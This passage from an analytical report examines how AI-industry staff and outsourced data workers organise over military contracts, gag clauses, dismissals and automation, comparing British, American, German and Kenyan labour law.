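| Rivals | Microsoft and Amazon took some work; Palantir needed persuading | OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms |
| Government pressure | Officials complained | The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and set suppliers a deadline |
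| Management | Held debates and defended the contract | Did not announce the deal; had closed internal forums |
| Job market | Companies competed for engineers | Layoffs and automation had weakened engineers' position |

Contract value explains less than The Next Web's comparison suggests. It contrasts a Maven contract worth a few million dollars with a classified market worth tens of billions, but Google's managers in 2018 already hoped for $250 million a year. The potential follow-on business has grown since then. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, and Google now has other military contracts to protect.

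Management's actions partly explain the small number of signatures. In 2018, staff had weeks to circulate their letter while Google defended Maven in open debates. The closure of internal mailing lists had also made organising harder, as a former employee told Nolan. Google signed within hours of receiving the 2026 letter, so later signatures could not have influenced that decision, though they might still have pushed Google to renegotiate.

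Employees have also withheld less work since 2021 than in 2018. The engineers' refusal in 2018 delayed a feature that Google needed for future sales, whereas Liguori worked on electricity grids. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that union organisers at Google DeepMind have raised the idea of "research strikes". Such strikes would be closer to the 2018 refusal, because the Pentagon is buying the models these researchers improve.

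Google's return to military work began before its layoffs and before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so neither could have started it. Google won its share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022, a month before it announced 12,000 job cuts, and dropped its weapons pledge a year before the threats. The layoffs and threats may well have affected how much Google conceded in April 2026.

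A weak job market doesn't always prevent concessions. Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's services in 2025 while it was laying off thousands of people and firing protesters. In 2019, when engineers were scarce, it kept its army headset contract despite a staff letter. The 2025 campaigners had documentary evidence that a rule had been broken, and they were targeting a foreign customer. Google's employees had neither advantage in April 2026. The Pentagon is a domestic customer, it had not started using the models under the new deal, and the deal allowed almost any lawful use.

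Anthropic faced the same pressure from the Pentagon and rivals as Google, along with a harsher threat, and it refused the Pentagon's terms. Outside pressure therefore did not make acceptance inevitable, and the attitude of a company's leaders matters a great deal. But Anthropic's leaders already wanted the limits, so their refusal does not show that employees could have forced Google's leaders to adopt them.

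The evidence can't separate the effect of government threats from the effect of rivals being willing to take the contracts. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and signed with OpenAI on the same day, and either event could have persuaded Google that refusing would hurt it badly and change nothing. If the managers who reassured Turner in March were sincere and well informed, neither event had yet decided Google's position. Google's records from April might show what decided it.

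## Union recognition and the right to bargain over what is built

Google DeepMind's British staff asked for union recognition within days of the Pentagon deal. Recognition would oblige the company to negotiate with them, but only on subjects where the law requires it. In Britain and the United States, those subjects include pay and working time but generally not the choice of products and customers. Staff who want a say over a military contract can therefore either persuade their employer to negotiate about more than the law requires or make a demand about their own jobs that gets them part of what they want.

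### Pay, hours and holidays

A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily, in which case the two sides choose what to negotiate about. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee under Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The committee can force the employer to negotiate, but only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to add other subjects.

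Judges have read the statutory phrase "pay, hours and holidays" fairly generously. In *British Airline Pilots' Association v Jet2.com* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that Jet2 had to negotiate over rostering because it concerned the pilots' hours. A union at Google DeepMind could perhaps rely on this ruling to negotiate over weekend work before a model launch, but it would have far more trouble showing that the company's choice of customers concerns its members' hours.

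If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure, and a court can order the employer to follow it. The employer must then meet the union and discuss its proposals, but need not accept them. A recognised union can also demand information it needs for bargaining. That right covers only the subjects the union bargains over and has an exception for national security, so it would be a poor way to obtain a copy of a Pentagon contract.

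Organisers told Steinhorn that Google now argues that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over contracts or technologies. Google is right about what the law can compel, but it is free to discuss more. The unions know this limit, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, run jointly with the Communication Workers Union (CWU), asks for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and does not mention weapons.

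### The drive at Google DeepMind

The organisers' demands go well beyond the petition. Nolan reports that they want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped for a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board.

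The two unions wrote to management on 5 May 2026, after 98 per cent of the CWU members who voted at Google DeepMind had backed the bid. The company replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements are accurate, because the union had polled its own members and nobody had polled the whole staff. The union did not say how many members it had, so we cannot tell from the 98 per cent how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

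Accounts also differ on the date of the vote. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in May, while Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*, citing the Guardian, puts it in April. If April is right, members voted while the Pentagon deal was still a rumour.

Google had ten working days to respond and declined on the tenth. Its spokesperson called it a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026). This was legally correct but omitted everything that had led staff to organise. Google's offer of talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service, opened a negotiating period of 20 working days that the parties could extend.

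The talks did not produce an agreement. Bot Mutiny reports that John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had left the talks to its human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith throughout. When the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November, the organisers emailed all UK staff to say they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

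### Who would vote, and when

The committee will accept a union's application only if at least 10 per cent of the staff it wants to represent are members. The union then has to win a ballot, unless most of those staff have already joined. Until April 2026 a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of everyone entitled to vote. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the second condition. If 500 people in a group of 1,000 vote, a union can now win with 251 votes instead of 400.

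Reports give the size of the group as either 1,000 or 1,200. According to Bot Mutiny, the application covers roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn's figure of 1,200 is for the whole London office. The most likely explanation is that the unions have applied to represent most but not all of the office. The CWU's phrase, "over 1,000 workers", fits either number.

If the parties cannot agree on the boundary of the bargaining unit, the committee decides it. The CWU's technology branch and the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, could not agree on the place of managers in a unit of the foundation's British staff, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The committee set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. Google could similarly dispute the place of research leads who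 supervise a few colleagues.

It could also raise an earlier application. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns a previous attempt by the same unions at Google UK. If the committee accepts an application, the union normally has to wait three years before making another for substantially the same staff. The rule would apply only if the committee had accepted the first application and thought the two groups of staff were substantially the same.

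On 1 December Steinhorn said the vote was coming soon, but the committee had not yet published a ballot date or a decision ordering a ballot.

Since the end of October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to seek access to workplaces, in person or online, to meet and recruit staff. If an employer refuses, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose terms. Another union, Prospect, which represents professional and technical workers, announced an access agreement with Google on 2 November. The agreement lets it recruit at the company's UK offices, including King's Cross in London, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

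Google has about 7,000 employees in Britain, so Prospect can now approach far more people than the DeepMind organisers are trying to represent. But the access agreement only lets Prospect talk to staff. Google has not agreed to negotiate with Prospect, which is not one of the unions in the DeepMind application. Google could usually stop a rival union from using the statutory procedure for a group of staff by recognising Prospect for the same people, but an access agreement doesn't have that effect.

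### Can a union strike over a customer?

British unions can call a strike without being recognised, but they need a properly run ballot and a "trade dispute", which section 244 of the 1992 Act defines as one mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. If a judge finds no trade dispute, the employer can get an injunction and sue the union for its losses.

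The most useful precedent is *BBC v Hearn*. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute and granted an injunction. Lord Denning suggested, however, that the union could have asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa. He thought that if the BBC had refused, there would have been a trade dispute.

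Lord Cross rejected that approach in a shipping case, *Universe Tankships* (1982). He wrote that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by demanding that the employer add a suitable clause.

A strike to make Google leave Israel would closely resemble the BBC case. A strike for the right to refuse military work would have a better chance, because it concerns tasks the strikers themselves have to perform. But Google's lawyers could argue that the union mainly wanted to end the contracts, and could quote many of its public statements as support. The "research strikes" that organisers have discussed, in which staff would stop improving the Gemini models, would raise the same problem.

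### American law protects protest more than bargaining

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company could not lawfully fire seven machinists for walking out of a freezing workshop. The 2018 Google walkout over sexual harassment was a dispute of this kind, since it concerned the employees' own treatment at work.

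A letter against a drone contract is much less certain of protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed workers to campaign on wider political questions that affect them as employees, such as the minimum wage, but said that protection ends when that connection becomes too "attenuated". In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Engineers who publicly attack their employer's AI for what it does to people abroad would face a similar argument. They would be safer if they also objected to having to work on it.

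When employees keep working but refuse a particular task, the National Labor Relations Board generally treats the refusal as a partial strike, which the law does not protect. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 were therefore probably in a weaker legal position than if they had walked out altogether.

American employers must negotiate in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the two sides may discuss any other lawful subject, called a permissive subject, if both are willing, but that neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on it.

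The US Supreme Court held in *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979) that factory canteen prices are a mandatory subject of bargaining, so a union can insist on negotiating over them. Two years later, in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB*, it listed "product type and design" among decisions with only an indirect effect on employment. An American union therefore probably can't insist on negotiating over whether a factory makes weapons.

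Employers must still negotiate over the effects of decisions they are allowed to make alone. If a laboratory moved 50 researchers to a military project, their union could bargain over transfers, training and workload. It could also argue that a right to decline the assignment is a working condition. That argument is stronger than one against the contract itself, though an employer would say that such a right would in effect let staff veto the contract.

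Unions that refuse work for political reasons may break the law. In 1980 dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a business that is not the union's real opponent, even though the dockworkers had a political motive. A union that stopped work to make a cloud company drop a foreign customer could expect its opponents to cite this case.

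In the United States, staff who win control over what is built could also lose their right to unionise. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court found that professors had so much control over the university's academic policy that they counted as managers, who have no right to unionise under the National Labor Relations Act. If AI researchers won real authority over which products to release, an employer might claim that they too had become managers. A committee that could only advise would carry less of this risk but would also have less power.

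### What a German works council can stop

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, a body separate from any union that British and American employees lack. The employer needs the council's consent before introducing technology for monitoring staff. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also consult an outside expert when it needs to assess AI, usually at the employer's expense.

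This gives German staff real power over AI, but only over the AI that their employer uses on them. A works council at a German drone maker, for example, could delay software that times the engineers' work, but not the software that steers the drone. Even that power has limits, and in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court reasoned that the company could not see what staff did with it.

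In larger companies, an economic committee also gets information about investment and production plans, so staff may learn of a military project earlier than Google's did. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. The chair, whom shareholders can choose, has a second vote to break a tie, so the shareholders' side can outvote staff who oppose a contract.

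German courts have gone furthest on the individual right to refuse. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a drug company who refused to help develop a treatment for nausea. They had learned that the company saw a possible use for it among soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work. The employer may still dismiss the employee if it has no other work for her.

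| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can compel | Negotiation over pay, hours and holidays | Negotiation over wages, hours and working conditions | Consent to monitoring technology; information on production plans |
| Choice of military customers | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Staff can object on the supervisory board, but shareholders can outvote them |
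| Refusing a military task | A union can ask for the right | Probably open to bargaining; refusing alone is risky | Employers must consider conscience |

A right to refuse is therefore the DeepMind demand that lawyers could most easily defend in all three countries. It is also the easiest for Google to accommodate, since the company has plenty of other work to offer employees who refuse.

### A union without recognition

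Staff can organise without waiting for a legal right to bargain, as the Alphabet Workers Union has done. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America and has operated since 2021, though Google has not recognised it as representing the company's own employees. Anyone at Alphabet can join, including contractors, and members pay 1 per cent of their earnings in dues.

In its first months, the union filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board for Shannon Wait, a contractor at a Google data centre whose employer had suspended her. She got her job back, and a settlement required a notice telling workers they could discuss their pay. The union can also campaign against Project Nimbus or a Pentagon contract without first showing that these are mandatory subjects of bargaining. But Google can legally ignore its demands, which it could not do if a recognised union asked to negotiate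 over wages.

The union has sought formal recognition for some smaller groups. In April 2023, contractors working on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 for union representation. Google refused to negotiate, saying the contracting firm was the workers' only employer. When a company disputes who employs the voters, getting a meeting can take years even after a unanimous vote.

### Union contracts that restrict AI

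Some unions have won enforceable rules on AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023. Under its agreement with the Hollywood studios, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". A writer could use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio could not require it. Studios also had to tell writers when any material they handed over came from AI. The guild reserved its right to argue that training AI on members' scripts was unlawful, because the two sides could not settle that question.

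The Communications Workers of America reached an agreement in December 2023 covering about 300 people who test video games for ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary. The agreement incorporated Microsoft's AI principles, including that systems should "treat all people fairly", and a goal of using AI "without causing workers harm". It required ZeniMax to notify the union if AI might affect members' work and to negotiate over the effects on request. In 2025, staff ratified a full contract with AI protections.

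The duty to give notice is more useful than Microsoft's principles, because an arbitrator can easily establish whether ZeniMax told the union about a new testing tool but would struggle to decide whether that tool treats all people fairly. Still, unlike Google's staff in 2018, the testers put the principles into an agreement with a union, which made them harder for the company to withdraw on its own.

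Neither agreement limits who an employer can sell AI to. The Hollywood clauses come closest to governing a product, because a rule about who writes a script also governs what kind of script the audience gets. The writers could present that rule as a matter of their own jobs and credits, but researchers at an AI laboratory can't do the same with an army's use of a model they have finished building.

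British workers have tried to bargain directly over what their employers make. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, which depended heavily on military orders and was cutting jobs, published a plan for about 150 alternative products, including heat pumps and kidney machines. They tied the plan to an ordinary union concern by arguing that socially useful work would save their jobs. Management refused to negotiate over it. The stewards had expertise, a detailed proposal and recognition in the company's factories, but no law obliged their employer to discuss what it made.

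A union contract at Google DeepMind might follow the ZeniMax model. Google could agree to tell the union before it offers a model to a military customer, explain the intended use and let staff decline the work without harming their pay or promotion prospects. An arbitrator could enforce these duties if the agreement made them binding, though British collective agreements usually aren't. Google would still decide whether to sign the military contract.

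### The right to criticise an employer

Until a union has such an agreement, staff who object rely mostly on their individual rights. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers in Britain learned how little their contracts let them say. Sofia Liguori, who resigned over the company's military work, made public a clause that barred her for life from disparaging the company. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI laboratory with a term as strict.

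Google gave way in stages. New hires would no longer face restrictions after they left, but existing contracts would stay the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google then promised British staff that it would not enforce the old clauses, as Breese reported in *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026). By December it was also considering amending the old contracts, Steinhorn writes.

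An amendment would be much safer than a promise. A court might well hold Google to its promise if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to risk being sued to find out. Liguori told Breese that she had been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

British law already overrides part of the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which includes information about a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and she faces stricter conditions if she goes to the press. The Act might protect a researcher who revealed that a targeting system ignored a legal safeguard, but it doesn't protect the opinion that her employer should not sell to armies.

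In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, declined to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. The company then released former staff from the agreement.

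On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risk, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

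California's SB 53 adopted some of this. Since January 2026 it has protected staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law forbids the conduct. Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel.

But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These provisions don't protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that her company's model is choosing targets badly.

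### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

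The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

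Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control who sends out security details or unreleased results, even to a trusted evaluator. It can also enforce a vague rule more strictly against people whose criticism it dislikes. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material.

SB 53 may not help the researchers much. It probably covers staff who did their kind of work, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. The researchers would have to show that they had also raised a qualifying danger with an official or a responsible manager, and that OpenAI fired them for doing so.

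Most American union contracts require an employer to have "just cause" for a dismissal and let the union take the case to an independent arbitrator. Job security is a mandatory subject of bargaining, so a union at an AI company could insist on negotiating over it without mentioning the company's products. With a just-cause clause, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator what the three researchers sent to METR and why it justified firing them.

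## Whose interests organised workers represent

A just-cause clause would help staff who want to warn the public about their employer. Many supporters of organising argue more broadly that worker power serves the public because engineers see the dangers of AI before regulators or voters can. An article in IPS Journal made this argument in May 2026, citing the union drive at Google DeepMind. But the most powerful collective action by AI staff so far was against a board that existed to restrain their company. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave, and they defeated the board.

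### The OpenAI letter

OpenAI began as a non-profit but could not raise enough money that way to build large models. In 2019 it set up a company that investors could buy into and left the non-profit's board in control. According to Fortune (2023), investors and employees had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter came first, even at their own expense. Under the charter, the organisation's main duty is to humanity, so the directors could put safety ahead of profit.

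On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave staff no examples. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

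OpenAI's board kept its legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company's staff could make that right worthless. Belfield's account of bargaining power explains why. A breakdown in negotiations would have ruined OpenAI, which could not replace 97 per cent of its workforce, while Microsoft had promised every employee a job. Investors were also pressing the board to give in, and the remaining executives had advised the directors to resign. Unlike most organisers, who have to overcome their managers' resistance, these employees had their managers' support.

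According to the letter, the directors had said that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). A charity set up to protect humanity might have good reason to close a dangerous laboratory. But the staff were threatening to move the laboratory to Microsoft, where they would have built much the same models without a non-profit board above them. Another company was ready to take over the work, which is also why many protests against military contracts fail.

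Employees also had a lot of money at stake. They held units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's future profits, and investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. One employee told Business Insider soon afterwards that nobody had wanted to work for Microsoft, which suggests that at least some signatories were bluffing.

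The money doesn't prove the employees signed for selfish reasons. Someone with no financial stake could have concluded that a board which removed a popular chief executive without explanation was incompetent. Ten days after the dismissal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* described it as conventional wisdom that the board had overplayed its hand. A law firm hired by OpenAI later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. So the employees may not have made anyone less safe. But they acted before anyone had investigated, and they would have had the same power if the directors had been right about a serious danger.

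Supermajority turnout, which Jane McAlevey emphasised in her work on union organising, can show that workers are strong enough to win, but not that outsiders will benefit.

### The workers a contractor employs

People in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI's models could learn to filter it out. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, and were not among OpenAI's 770 employees. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work and that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. A labeller who wanted a rise had to ask Sama, whose budget depended on the price OpenAI had agreed to pay.

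Data workers label data, rate a model's answers or moderate content, usually through a contractor. The client sets the standards and often supplies the software, while the contractor hires, pays and dismisses the staff. If the staff unionise, the contractor may be unable to offer what they want, and the client can say it isn't their employer. The client can also end the contract. IPS Journal points out that American law makes this worse, because it only requires a company to bargain with its own employees, not everyone in its supply chain.

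Researchers sometimes leave out data workers too. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) acknowledges their labour but uses "AI workers" to mean only researchers and engineers. The archive that Boag and colleagues studied has a similar bias, so most of the evidence about what "AI workers" want comes from the best-paid ones.

### The Kenyan moderators

Data workers in Kenya have gone furthest in challenging this arrangement. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023 Sama announced it would close the moderation centre. More of its moderators, 183 in all, sued that March, saying that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

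Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but the judges disagreed. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, one judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had used Facebook's own software to review posts. In June 2023, his interim orders required Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide psychiatric care. Mediation failed that autumn, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go to trial.

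In May 2023 more than 150 people who did work for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed Africa's first union of content moderators, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Kenyan labellers set up their own association in early 2025. A Kenyan court has also ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from a workplace's collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

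The moderators have established that they can sue Meta, but they have not won damages. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in both cases, and the petitioners considered asking the Chief Justice to step in. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November a campaign group called the Oversight Lab was still asking for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

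Kenya's parliament may make any court victory hard to repeat. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) says that Sama took its legal troubles to the president, William Ruto. In November 2024 the government's allies introduced a bill that would make outsourcing companies responsible for their employees' claims. The bill would let future workers sue Sama but not Meta, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals. Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting that "nobody will take you to court again". Meta has denied lobbying for the bill.

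The government's leader in the National Assembly said the bill would recognise remote outsourced staff as employees, which the current law, written for people with a physical workplace, does not clearly do (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)). That would help workers whose employer denies employing them, but not those whose employer can't afford the damages. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law, and that the bill was still at its second reading in July.

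Ruto said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. The threat was believable because journalists had found that Meta's moderation work had moved from Kenya to Ghana. Google's engineers worry that a rival company will take over a contract they refuse, and Kenya's moderators also have to worry that the work will move to another country.

### Google's raters and Barcelona's moderators

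Google also relies on contractors' staff to rate its AI. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's products, according to The Nation (2025). Some came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. An organiser estimated that Google might use as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors, so a union at any one contractor would represent a small part of this workforce.

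In early 2025 GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people, and in April its raters published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports allegations that the raters were training a system that could replace them, and that GlobalLogic replaced experienced staff who asked for more with cheaper workers. Raters at another Google contractor had done better in January 2023, when they won a pay rise to about $14 an hour.

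Writers and design analysts whom Accenture employed to do Google work have won the most important legal ruling. In 2023, shortly before the team voted on whether to unionise, the companies announced that they would cut most of its jobs. One of the team's trainers told Fortune (2023) that this appeared to be an attempt to stop the vote. The staff voted for the union anyway. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and Accenture were joint employers and that both must bargain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can now contest the ruling in court, three years after the vote.

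Even a recognised union may not speak for everyone affected. In 2025 Telus, another of Meta's contractors, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona when its moderation contract ended. The main unions agreed the terms. A smaller union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions may have judged that a guaranteed payment was better than a long lawsuit, but a moderator with a discrimination claim could reasonably have disagreed.

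### When AI arrives in tech workers' own jobs

Engineers have recently begun to share some of the data workers' complaints. In spring 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. It also moved thousands of people to AI teams, where some said they were labelling data, and then laid off about a tenth of its workforce. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) quotes one employee's message in an internal chat: "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

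More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording. In June the company said they could pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. The concession was quick but small, because the pauses are short and staff have no say in what Meta does with the data. A Meta employee in London responded to the same grievances by starting a union drive.

Oracle's staff organised too late to have much leverage. They had already lost their jobs, so they couldn't withhold their labour and had little left to threaten except bad publicity. In April, more than 600 of them signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer healthcare cover. They said Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those, and Bansal reports that nothing happened.

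At Amazon, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter in November 2025, a month after the company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. The letter criticised Amazon's "warp-speed" approach to AI and called for clean energy for data centres, a say for ordinary staff in how AI affected their jobs, and no use of Amazon's AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. It drew together people who cared about their own jobs and people who cared about migrants or the climate. But the signatories were roughly 0.3 per cent of Amazon's corporate workforce of about 350,000.

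The Alphabet Workers Union has chosen to deal with jobs first. It wants Google to offer voluntary exits before compulsory layoffs, end quotas for performance ratings and protect workers on visas. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that once staff understand how the company will handle their jobs, "we can start making more powerful demands". This order makes sense if fear keeps staff quiet, but once members have job security, they may see no reason to pursue the harder demands.

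### Where staff and the public want the same thing

Job protection helps the public most directly when employees know something outsiders need to know. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers they had reviewed videos from Meta's smart glasses showing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Britain's data regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's opened an investigation. Less than two months after the reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said it would have to make 1,108 people redundant, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

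Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama denied this and said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement thought the standards were "standards of secrecy". The timing supports his suspicion but does not prove it. Either way, the disclosure benefited the people who were filmed, while the people who made it possible had no protection against losing the contract.

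Staffing levels can also matter to both groups. A lawsuit in Kenya accuses Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. One of the petitioners is Abrham Meareg, whose father was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. The petitioners want Meta to hire enough moderators with the right languages and local knowledge, and to create a $1.6 billion fund for victims. The court was due to hear arguments on 12 November 2026 about new evidence (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). More moderators would mean more jobs, lighter workloads and probably faster removal of dangerous posts. If Meta demanded faster removal without hiring anyone, it might help victims but increase moderators' workloads.

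The two groups' interests diverge when a harmful product is profitable. OpenAI's staff stood to gain financially from the company's growth, as employees with shares do at most AI companies, and a rule that delays a profitable model may cost them a lot of money. Employees of a military contractor may defend a weapons programme because they need the income to pay their mortgages. Interests can also diverge over automation. Software that filtered out most violent videos would spare moderators the trauma but eliminate many of their jobs, while users would mainly care whether it worked.

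A severance claim like the one at Oracle hardly affects the public. That doesn't make it less legitimate, since workers deserve fair treatment whether or not anyone else benefits. But we can learn little about a union's public value from its strength until we know what it is asking for.

### Does automation leave engineers with less power?

Companies have laid off close to 400,000 tech workers since the start of 2025, Bansal reported in June 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Emily Mazo, who studies collective action in the industry at Columbia University, told Bansal that tech workers feel much more precarious than five or ten years ago. Freedman made the same point about Google, where staff used to know they could easily find another job.

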